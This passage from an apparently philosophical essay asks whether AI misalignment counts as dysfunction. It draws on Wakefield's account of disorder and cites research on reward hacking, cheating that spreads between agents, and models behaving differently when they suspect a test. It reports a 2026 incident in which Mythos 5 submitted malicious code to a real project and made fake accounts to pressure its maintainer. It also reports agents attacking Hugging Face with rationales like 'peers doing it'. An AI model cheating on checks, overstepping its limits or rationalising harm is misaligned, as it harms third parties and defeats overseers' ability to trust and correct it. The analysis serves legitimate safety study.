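$A$ again measures how much better the answer did than expected. Even when the problem, the cheat and $A$ are the same, a different $c$ moves the weights in a different direction. Training under one condition makes the model more likely to cheat without permission, and training under the other makes it more likely to cheat with permission. Each change then affects other behaviour through what the network already associates with that kind of cheating.

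The experiment supports two classifications. The cheating is a specification error because, like the boat's circling, it earned more reward than honest work. The wider misconduct is underspecification because none of the programming problems gave the model a chance to frame a colleague, so a model that cheats only on tests and one that also frames colleagues would earn equal rewards in training. In the coin agent's case, the alternative network that fitted the training levels equally well was hypothetical, but here the researchers produced the alternative by giving the model permission to cheat.

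On the etiological account, the wider misconduct is a by-product rather than a dysfunction, but it could cause a dysfunction by interfering with what the model learned from earlier honesty training.

Someone who thinks all misalignment is design error can reasonably reply that, if the specification includes what the developers tell the model, training without permission used a specification that contradicted itself. Golechha and colleagues, for example, explicitly asked their models not to use the cheats but rewarded them for doing so. Buda and colleagues would call this inconsistency a design mistake, and permission fixes it by changing the instructions instead of the reward. But this doesn't explain why such an inconsistency should lead a model to frame a colleague. Nor does the inconsistency always produce that result, since other open models given similar training, even with emphatic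 prohibitions in the prompt, cheated frequently but otherwise behaved normally.

The replication by Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found less encouraging results for giving models permission to cheat. They trained four open models, which nearly always learned to cheat but showed broader misconduct less consistently. In the setting closest to Jose and Stastny's, the worst models averaged between 4 and 6.4 percent across the tests of misconduct, mostly because of one or two tests. Golechha and colleagues also compared six versions of the instructions, with one training run for each, and models given permission to cheat showed the most misconduct on those tests. In a later discussion, they agreed that the low rates and wide error bars make this comparison hard to interpret. Jose and Stastny's five runs per condition are better evidence, but they cover only one model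 and one set of tasks.

### The Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The model had access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The attempt failed. During the attempt, the model described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise.

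This could have been an honest mistake, since the rest of the network really was simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested that explanation. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from there. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation without internet access or asked it directly about the situation.

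After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but its behaviour didn't change. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. It mostly stopped only when the researchers also added a section that told it not to attack, and it still went ahead in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic ran replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 percent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 percent for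 three other models.

Models showed similar gaps before the incident. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described models that disavowed cheating when asked about it but cheated on METR's tasks anyway. METR concluded that the models understood what users wanted. If so, the cheating was not a capability failure, because the models had the relevant knowledge and could express it.

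### Is the gap between judgement and action a dysfunction?

In many runs, Mythos 5 apparently did not consider whether it was causing harm, rather than recognising the harm and going ahead regardless. Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about real harm in between 11 and 57 percent of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model. If asked, the model would often have judged the action to be wrong. People have similar gaps between judgement and action, and the couple who freeze a few metres from a bomb shelter are not ill. On a design-based account, the gap is a dysfunction only if a mechanism that was supposed to make action follow judgement has failed.

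Mythos 5 may never have learned to apply its judgements about harm during long, difficult tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have generalised less well to such tasks than to direct questions. If training mostly rewarded good answers about harm and seldom tested restraint in the middle of a hard technical problem, a model that applies its judgements everywhere would have scored about the same as one that applies them only in conversation. This would be another case of underspecification, and no part of the network would have stopped working.

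Järviniemi and colleagues also have evidence for a less innocent explanation. They compiled 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. It also sometimes treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although the year was 2026. All of these arguments favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a general lack of reasoning ability doesn't explain them.

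Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a related finding by Kunvar Thaman that 72 percent of cheating episodes contained explicit rationales, which often presented the cheat as legitimate problem-solving. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions helped them finish tasks, whether or not the evidence supported those conclusions. They stress that their own evidence for this is indirect, because they lacked information about how Anthropic trained the model. If they are right, the biased reasoning did what training selected it to do. It would then not be a dysfunction on the etiological account, and the fault would lie in a reward that depended on finishing tasks, regardless of how the model reached its conclusions.

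The best candidate for a dysfunction is in the three runs where Mythos 5 ignored the instruction not to attack. In the other 22 it held back, so it evidently has some disposition to obey such an instruction, and training very probably selected for that. In the three exceptions, the disposition failed in just the kind of situation it is for. But a part can have a function that it performs imperfectly even when nothing has gone wrong with it, like the cheap dart gun that often misses. If every copy of Mythos 5 ignores such instructions in about one run in eight, this may be as well as the training ever made it work. (The instruction also appeared in the model's own summary rather than in a message from a user, where a prohibition would normally come.)

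Malfunction is much simpler to judge by the purposes of the people who deploy a model. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given". By that standard, Mythos 5 malfunctioned, whichever explanation is correct.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model's behavior can also change because of what other agents do, without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in a series of experiments. In one, 720 agents worked alone on programming problems, some of which had a faulty test or two tests that contradicted each other. A quarter of the agents saw only the task. The others also saw a working cheat, presented as an anonymous snippet, a teammate's accepted submission, or an accepted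 submission with a higher score. In other experiments, agents worked in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of which submissions the checker had accepted.

Later experiments varied who had apparently cheated (a teammate, or the agent itself on a previous try) and how many accepted cheaters the record contained, from none to three. Vaid concludes that cheating spreads from one agent to another.

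Most of the experiments used a single model, so agents with identical weights can behave differently depending on the agents around them. That doesn't make any copy dysfunctional by Floridi and colleagues' definition, which compares what copies are capable of. The identical weights also mean that the cheating didn't require a new learned goal, since the network was already disposed to cheat around certain agents and the experiment placed it among them. Similarly, Shah and colleagues' agent kept following its partner when the partner went the wrong way.

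Vaid found that seeing a cheat rejected did little to stop agents from cheating. It should have deterred an agent that cared only about its score, which suggests that the behaviour is better described as copying a teammate than as pursuing the reward. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes that training agents to work with helpers may also teach them to comply with and copy their peers by default. If those peers behaved well in training, the objective would have rewarded copying them as much as behaving well independently. On the etiological account, the resulting spread of cheating would be an environmental mismatch.

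In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood Research quotes one agent that noted the attack was outside the intended scope, added "However task impossible, peers doing it" and decided to continue. The incident is weaker evidence than Vaid's experiments. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the others' messages unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, so their peers may only have given them an excuse. Vaid avoided this problem by choosing which agents saw a cheat.

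Agents exposed to cheating don't always join in. Tbreak describes another swarm in which fake mathematical proofs spread through a shared library. About 24 percent of the agents audited the fakes, warned others or filed complaints, but they couldn't stop the cheating because they had no enforcement tools.

### Do models that cheat misfunction?

Floridi and colleagues allow that a whole type of software can misfunction if it has a bad side effect that a comparable type avoids. The security company Gray Swan has compared cheating by AI agents across models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the company's results for 25 scenarios in which an agent could raise its score without doing the task.

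| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The spread in cheating rates makes it hard to argue that cheating is unavoidable in capable agents, as pollution is in petrol cars. Gemini 3.8 Flash seems to meet all three conditions for misfunction, because it cheated in most runs, people have an obvious reason to avoid that, and Astra, which does the same sort of work, hardly cheated at all. This seems to hold even if Astra is an unfair comparison for a model built to be cheap and fast, since Floridi and colleagues require only that a comparable type without the fault be possible in principle, and nobody has suggested that a cheap model has to cheat.

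Even the best model doesn't avoid the fault completely. Gray Swan, as quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, recommends a rate "very close to 0%" because agents meet such opportunities many times a day. Suppose an agent meets 50 of them and each is independent of the others. At 62.8 percent, it would cheat about 31 times. At 0.8 percent, the chance of at least one cheat is still

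$$1 - 0.992^{50} \approx 0.33.$$

"Misfunction" is a slightly odd word for this, as it was for the boat. A camera that burns its user still takes the picture, but an agent that cheats usually hasn't done the task, so the cheating is more a failure to do the job than a side effect. The rates also don't show why the models differ. A high rate could come from a reward that favored cheating, from training data that never separated cheating from honest work, or from copying people who cut corners.

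Mythos 5 and its successor, Mythos 5.1, make a closer comparison because they have nearly the same purpose. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 invented security exercises, all simulated, and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 made such attempts in 60 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent. The researchers don't conclude from this that Anthropic found and fixed the fault, because the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that they were in a test of alignment. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2 percent of runs.

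### What behaviour alone cannot show

The same exercises show that a low rate may reveal little about a learned goal. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored zero. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning mainly cited harm or the limits of the task, while GPT-5.5's mainly cited practical obstacles. That reasoning suggests GPT-5.5 might well attack if the obstacles went away, despite its score of zero.

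A little probability makes the general point. Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be two possible learned goals and $D$ the behaviour that testers have observed. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(G_1 \mid D)}{P(G_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid G_1)}{P(D \mid G_2)} \times \frac{P(G_1)}{P(G_2)}.$$

If both goals would have led to the same behaviour in those tests, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the tests don't change the odds. With the coin agent, researchers could tell the goals apart by moving the coin. This is harder with a model that behaves differently whenever it suspects a test, because the goals may then lead to different behaviour only in situations the testers can't reproduce. A model that suspects a test may also behave worse than it otherwise would. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32 percent of the exercises, but in 89 percent of runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might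 have behaved better if it had thought the targets were real.

Asking a model about cheating is not a reliable way to predict how learning to cheat will affect it. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating on tests as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, defended this view in debate and approved of its own cheats. By all these measures, it believed the claim in the permission prompt. Yet after the same reinforcement learning, it behaved worse than the cheating models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models.

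A model's written reasoning reveals more, and Järviniemi and colleagues relied on it heavily. But it is also model output, and it doesn't always match what the model does. Golechha and colleagues saw models reason towards an honest solution and then submit one that cheated.

Evidence from inside a network can distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity, a kind of persona, that a model already has before narrow fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning made 27.7 percent of the model's answers misaligned. Removing the pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced this to zero and made the answers more coherent. Adding the pattern to a model that had not been fine-tuned made it misaligned, and adding more made it more misaligned. The pattern overlaps with the one for the model's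 usual role as an assistant, so removing it might just have disrupted that role. But the misalignment still disappeared when the researchers left the overlap out of what they removed.

Adding the persona was enough to produce misconduct in a model whose safety training was intact, which counts against simple erosion. This result fits the finding by Zhang and colleagues that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts how badly it will behave afterwards. The bias that led from insecure code to broad malice was apparently present before fine-tuning. If initial training on text kept the persona because it helped the model predict what unpleasant people write, then on the etiological account the persona has a function and is performing it, though in a setting where nobody wants it to.

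A similar experiment could help to explain the gap in Mythos 5. When someone asks the model whether an attack would hurt a real person, some internal state presumably represents the harm. Researchers could look for that state while the model attacks. If it is absent, the model forms the judgement only when asked, and nothing need have malfunctioned. If it is present but does not affect what the model does, researchers could examine earlier versions of the network to see whether training had once made this state restrain the model's actions. If it had, the state's failure to restrain them now would be a dysfunction, even on the etiological account.

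## What follows from calling a misaligned goal a dysfunction

If researchers found that some internal state had once restrained Mythos 5 and no longer did, the model would have a dysfunction. On Wakefield's account, though, a dysfunction is a disorder only if it harms whoever has it. The attack threatened a software maintainer, and it isn't obvious that it harmed Mythos 5.

### Whose harm, and who judges it

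In *Does the harm component of the harmful dysfunction analysis need rethinking?*, a reply to the philosophers Russell Powell and Eric Scarffe, Wakefield and Conrad (2019) restate the harm condition and say social values determine what counts as harm to the individual. Powell and Scarffe keep the dysfunction condition but replace the harm condition. For them, a state is a disease only if it involves a biological dysfunction that "is, or would be, properly disvalued".

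According to *Valuable Harmful Dysfunctions* (Ballesteros and Batalla, 2024), Wakefield uses "social values" to mean values that have survived argument. He calls it absurd to read the term as majority opinion, which would let a prejudiced society decide what is harmful. The paper adds that he and Conrad deny that the feelings of either the patient or the doctor determine whether something is harmful. The harm must also come directly from the dysfunction. Losing language after a brain injury meets this requirement, but the harm that gay people suffer from prejudice does not.

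Fagerberg reports that Rachel Cooper challenges the idea that harm is whatever society disvalues. In *Wakefield on harm, health, and homosexuality*, Boorse (2024) thinks Wakefield should delete all his remarks about social values, partly because, in Boorse's view, they rest on a false cultural relativism about ethics. That charge is only partly fair, since Wakefield denies that current opinion is final. But Wakefield doubts that anyone can find values that hold across all cultures, which leaves it unclear what would make the outcome of an argument about values correct.

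Ballesteros and Batalla think the harm condition can also classify too many conditions as disorders. Their example is Jean Améry, a philosopher who survived Auschwitz and rejected psychiatrists' usual diagnosis of Holocaust survivors. Améry admitted that his resentment was in a sense disordered, because it cut him off from the future. He kept it anyway, so that the perpetrators would have to face what they had done. Ballesteros and Batalla argue that such a condition could be a harmful dysfunction and still have moral value, in which case it should not count as a disorder. Wakefield could reply that a disorder may have a good effect and still be a disorder, just as a broken leg is still a disorder if it keeps a soldier out of a battle.

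A similar case could arise in AI. If corrupted weights left the broadband company's chatbot unable to withhold information about free cancellation, a component would have stopped doing its job, but customers would be better off. It is doubtful that anyone could *properly* disvalue this, so Powell and Scarffe's condition would probably exclude it.

Their condition also does not specify who the victim must be. If one extended it from biology to machines, a dysfunction that endangered other people could meet it. Wakefield's condition cannot be extended this way, because he holds that harm to others does not make a healthy typhoid carrier ill.

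### Goals that harm other people

Some psychiatric diagnoses depend on harm to others. In *Should Behavior Harmful to Others Be a Sufficient Criterion of Mental Disorders?*, Münch, Walter and Müller examine antisocial personality disorder, whose criteria include lying, fighting and repeatedly breaking the law. Many people who meet these criteria are content with their character. An estimated 2 percent of the population have the diagnosis, compared with 47 to 80 percent of male prisoners, and Münch and colleagues suspect that it mainly describes criminal behaviour. Prisoners are often distressed, but being distressed about imprisonment doesn't mean they are distressed about their personality. Münch and colleagues conclude that the case for dropping the diagnosis is stronger than the case for keeping it.

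Researchers also disagree about whether psychopathy involves a dysfunction. Krupp, Sewall and colleagues (2013), in *Psychopathy, adaptation, and disorder*, argue that psychopathy is an evolved strategy. They had found that it was associated with less violence against genetic relatives, as one might expect if natural selection had shaped it. A critical reply, *Is psychopathy a disorder or an adaptation?*, points to a theory that psychopathic people are poor at processing signs of fear and distress in others, so a mechanism that normally inhibits aggression has failed.

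A misaligned goal can raise the same question. A model's exploitation of people would resemble the evolved strategy if training had rewarded it, and the failed inhibition if training had given the model a working restraint that later broke. The victims would be equally badly off, so we could not tell from their injuries which had happened.

The harm need not have happened yet. A hidden objective might do nothing for months, like many medical conditions. Boorse (2024), in *Wakefield’s Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, gives the example of emphysema, which pathologists define by damage to the lung's air spaces. Symptoms don't appear until at least a third of the working tissue has stopped functioning. In a University at Buffalo discussion, *Harm as a necessary component of the concept of medical disorder*, one participant reads Wakefield and Conrad as accepting that a dysfunction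 can count as a disorder if its fully developed form is typically harmful. The participant worries that this would turn many harmless dysfunctions into disorders. On that reading, a dangerous fault in an AI system could count as a disorder before it hurt anyone, if harm to others counted at all.

### Does it matter whether the system has welfare?

A system has welfare if things can go well or badly *for it*. If a model has no welfare, it cannot have a disorder in Wakefield's sense, however badly damaged it is. Plants and fungi raise the same difficulty, since biologists call them diseased although they presumably feel nothing. Dussault (2021), in *Wakefield’s harmful dysfunction analysis of disorder and the problem of defining harm*, considers the possible solution that an organism has an interest in its parts performing their functions. Every dysfunction would then harm the organism, so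 the harm condition would no longer exclude any dysfunction.

The same solution gives odd results for machines. In the earlier example, corrupted weights make an imaginary boat drift out of the lagoon and finish the race. If the boat had an interest in performing the function that training selected, finishing the race would harm it.

If a misaligned model does have welfare, it could have a disorder, but whether it had one would not depend on the risks that people worry about. Its developers may retrain it or shut it down, and either might be bad for it. But these are other people's reactions to its behaviour, like a prison sentence, so they do not meet Wakefield's requirement of direct harm. A model that got satisfaction from a goal that was terrible for everyone else would have no disorder. A model that suffered because two of its parts were in conflict might have one, provided that a part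 had failed, even if the model never hurt anybody.

One could still argue that a misaligned system is worse off without realising it, perhaps because it cannot have good relations with people. Münch and colleagues consider the same argument about antisocial personality and object that it assumes a particular view of a good life. For an AI system, the developer would probably supply that view.

### When the maker sets the function

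Natural selection gives human traits their functions regardless of what anyone wants, so Cartwright's critics could appeal to something other than the wishes of slaveholders when they denied that running away was a disease. But an AI system gets its function from its developer, who is often the first to complain about the result. Calling the system "dysfunctional" may therefore seem to mean only that its maker doesn't want it to be that way.

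Under *DSM-5*, the American diagnostic manual, a conflict between a person and society is not a mental disorder unless it results from a dysfunction in the person (quoted by Münch and colleagues). Under a similar rule for AI, a conflict with the developer would not be a dysfunction unless something in the system had failed to perform its function. But if the system's function is whatever the developer currently wants, every conflict with the developer is such a failure, so the rule would never keep a conflict from being called a dysfunction.

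The best reply is that setting a standard and applying it happen at different times. A shepherd who bred dogs to herd sheep may find the herding a nuisance now that he sells them to people in flats. The herding is still not a dysfunction, because the shepherd's new wishes don't change what the dogs were bred for. Similarly, developers can publish a specification in January and dislike what their model does in June. Anyone can then check whether the behaviour departs from the January specification.

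| | The developer wants the behaviour in June | The developer does not want it in June |
|---|---|---|
| **The January specification allows it** | No complaint | A change of mind, or a mistake in the specification |
| **The January specification forbids it** | A departure that happens to be welcome | A departure that outsiders can confirm |

"Unwanted" covers the right-hand column and "contrary to the specification" covers the bottom row, so the two do not mean the same thing. The difference is only as clear as the specification. An instruction to "be helpful and avoid harm" rules out nearly anything its author might later dislike. Comparing a model's behaviour with even a precise specification can show only that the model departed from it, not that a mechanism failed, because the model may never have learned the required behaviour.

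A training history is harder to adjust to present wishes, because nobody can change what a past reward depended on. It can also conflict with the developer's judgment. OpenAI disliked the boat's circling, but its own training run had rewarded the behavior. If a developer can be wrong about whether its product is broken, "dysfunctional" means more than "unwanted". The developer chose the reward, but a standard can still apply to whoever set it, as laws apply to the legislators who wrote them.

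The developer usually holds the training records, so outsiders can check its diagnosis only if it lets them see the data and the rewards. The records limit what the developer can plausibly call a dysfunction, but they don't always settle the question. They may fit several descriptions of the system's function, as the coin agent's records did, and a developer could choose the one that suits its complaint.

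### Thirty-two machine disorders

*Psychopathia Machinalis* (Watson and Hessami, 2025) is the most elaborate attempt to describe AI failures in psychiatric terms. It lists 32 "dysfunctions" in seven groups, with Latin names and human counterparts. It defines a synthetic pathology as a persistent, maladaptive departure from "normative or intended operation" that significantly impairs a system's function, reliability or alignment. Isolated errors and simple bugs don't count. The word "intended" raises the problem of authority again. "Normative" might provide an independent standard, but the paper describes the healthy baseline as adherence to intended goals and ethical constraints, without saying whose ethics.

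The causes they suggest are more useful for deciding whether anything has failed. These four entries differ a good deal:

| Entry | What the system does | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic Hyperempathy | Puts a user's comfort ahead of accuracy | Training over-rewarded "niceness" |
| Hallucination of Origin | Invents a personal history | Fiction and autobiography in the training data |
| Terminal Value Rebinding | Gradually reinterprets its goals while keeping the same words for them | Ambiguous encoding of the goals |
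| Memetic Autoimmune Disorder | Treats its own training as hostile and tries to reject it | Adversarial criticism of the system |

Parasitic Hyperempathy is a design flaw if Watson and Hessami are right about the cause. Like the boat, the system does what it was rewarded for, and they expect more balanced rewards to correct it.

Hallucination of Origin looks more like an environmental mismatch. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 said that it grew up in Dayton, Ohio. People have childhoods, so training on their writing favours plausible remarks about growing up, and the chatbot made one where it was false. This could have happened without any part of the chatbot failing. Whether the design is also flawed depends on the chatbot's purpose, since one built to play fictional characters should invent a past.

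Terminal Value Rebinding could cover two different problems. If the goal's encoding was ambiguous from the start, the system may never have had the intended goal, and this is underspecification. If the system did have the goal, but a working component that maintained it later stopped doing so, this would be a dysfunction. Both histories could produce the same behaviour.

Memetic Autoimmune Disorder contains the best candidate for a dysfunction, though the example fits the description badly. Watson and Hessami cite a version of GPT-4o that, after fine-tuning on poisoned data, gave instructions it would previously have refused. Their summary gives no sign that the model treated anything as hostile. As with the model that stopped refusing after training on code, this is a dysfunction if the refusals disappeared as a side effect, but probably not if the poisoned data rewarded compliance. Wakefield's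 account of a cold might suggest a dysfunction even then, because a cell that copies a virus has not acquired a new function of its own. But the case for a dysfunction is weaker here, because the attacker's training acts on the same weights as the developer's, whereas the virus has an evolutionary history separate from the cell's.

### Does the analogy earn its keep?

Watson and Hessami say that their framework is an analogy and that they do not claim AI systems suffer or have mental illnesses. They chose psychiatry over engineering methods such as fault trees because it deals with persistent patterns of behaviour in a complex, adaptive system. They think its vocabulary can help researchers, developers and policymakers talk to one another, anticipate new failures and choose remedies. They want it to supplement technical explanations, for example by giving a cyberattack and its behavioural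 result separate names.

This is a reasonable defence of a vocabulary. To test theirs, Watson and Hessami asked 12 people to diagnose 20 short cases, choosing from three labels each time. On average, participants chose each case's most popular label 83.8 percent of the time. Each person's own answer helped determine which label was most popular, which inflates this figure. Twelve people guessing at random would score about 48 percent. One pair of self-described experts also reached a kappa of 0.70, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect.

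Some of the cases nearly stated the answer. In one, researchers had concluded that a model "lies about its own reasoning", and one of the options was "Lies about its own reasoning process". Others involved no AI disorder, but participants could not answer "none of these". One was about an engineer who founded a church to worship AI, and another was about a caching fault that showed ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. Watson and Hessami list the cause of that kind of leak as an implementation bug, although their definition excludes simple bugs.

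The boat was also one of the cases, and its three possible diagnoses were being so "nice" that it fails its task, inventing its own goals, and systematically pursuing the opposite of its goals. None fits an agent that very successfully pursued the score it was trained on. Participants might well have agreed on one of these diagnoses, but that would not show that anything in the boat had failed.

The difficulty is greater when a label is supposed to guide treatment, because Watson and Hessami sort failures by behaviour, and the same behaviour can need different remedies. Münch and colleagues make this point about people. In some patients with severe frontal-lobe epilepsy, antisocial behaviour stopped after surgery, but someone who deals drugs because everybody around them does may have nothing for a surgeon to correct. A diagnosis based on conduct alone would group these people together. Watson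 and Hessami do propose tracing a failure to its root, but that depends on the training records and the network's internals, and the psychiatric name adds little.

### Repair or redesign

Watson and Hessami's proposed remedies, which they call "therapeutic alignment", borrow from psychotherapy. Their version of cognitive behavioural therapy checks a model's written reasoning for contradictions and trains the model on corrected versions. Training can give a model values it never had, though words such as "therapy" and "heal" suggest that the model is returning to health.

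Repair makes a thing able to perform a function it already has. Redesign gives it a new function or changes how it is designed to perform an existing one. Replacing a kettle's corroded switch is a repair, while widening the steam channel on every kettle of the same model is a redesign. If poisoned fine-tuning has disabled an AI model's refusals, reloading the weights saved before the attack is about as clear a repair as is possible in software.

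Retraining the boat to finish the race is harder to classify. If the boat's function comes from its training history, retraining would be a redesign, because it would replace one function with another. If its function was always to race, because OpenAI wanted it to, retraining looks more like a repair. But OpenAI would have to change the reward, and the boat would end up with a policy that no earlier version had. Similarly, training with the coin moved in 2 percent of levels gave coin agents a disposition that the original never had, so there was no earlier, working agent to restore. Even someone who calls the original agent's run to the right a dysfunction would have to admit that correcting it took a new design.

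Neither word establishes whether developers may make the change. If a system had welfare, replacing a goal that mattered to it could harm it, even if the goal came from a dysfunction. Calling the replacement a "repair" makes it sound permissible and even kind, but does not remove that harm. Améry thought he had a right to refuse healing. Whether a model could have such a right is open to dispute, but a diagnosis of dysfunction does not rule it out.

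"Redesign" sounds more intrusive than "repair", but it may be urgent. New York isolated Mary Mallon because she was infecting people, which was a reason to isolate her whether or not she was ill herself. If a model is likely to hurt people, that danger is a reason to alter it, whether its goal is a broken version of a good one or exactly what training selected. In either case, developers would have to weigh the model's interests, if it has any, against the danger.

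### Who is answerable

People often treat a diagnosis as an excuse. A court may hold someone less responsible for an act caused by a mental disorder, and "the system malfunctioned" can sound like a similar excuse for the company that built it. A design flaw, however, sounds like the company's fault.

Boorse separates the question of whether a person has a disease from the question of whether the disease removes responsibility. He treats disease as a biological matter and suggests adding further conditions for practical purposes, so "disease that should remove civil or criminal responsibility" is a narrower category than disease. Athlete's foot, for example, is a disease but does not excuse a crime. One may reject his theory of disease and still accept this separation.

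The separation is at least as important for machines. If a kettle's switch corrodes, the kettle has a dysfunction, but the manufacturer may be to blame for using cheap metal, or the owner for ignoring a warning. The attacker who poisoned the model is responsible for the attack, and the developer may also be responsible if it let strangers fine-tune the model without adequate checks. A design flaw doesn't prove that the company is to blame, because it may have had no way to foresee the flaw.

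Diagnostic language can also hide the developer's part in a failure. A doctor is not normally responsible for the patient's condition, so a diagnosis focuses on what is wrong and what might help. An AI developer that diagnoses its own model chose the reward, the data and the release date, and is responsible for those choices even if the diagnosis is correct.

In the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic made decisions of this kind when it trained the model, and UK AISI made others when it set up the test. If researchers found a failed mechanism inside the model, that might help them judge what either organisation could have foreseen, because relying on a restraint that had worked in earlier tests is easier to justify than relying on an untested one. They would still need to know what each organisation had tested, what it knew about the risk and who could have cut off the connection.
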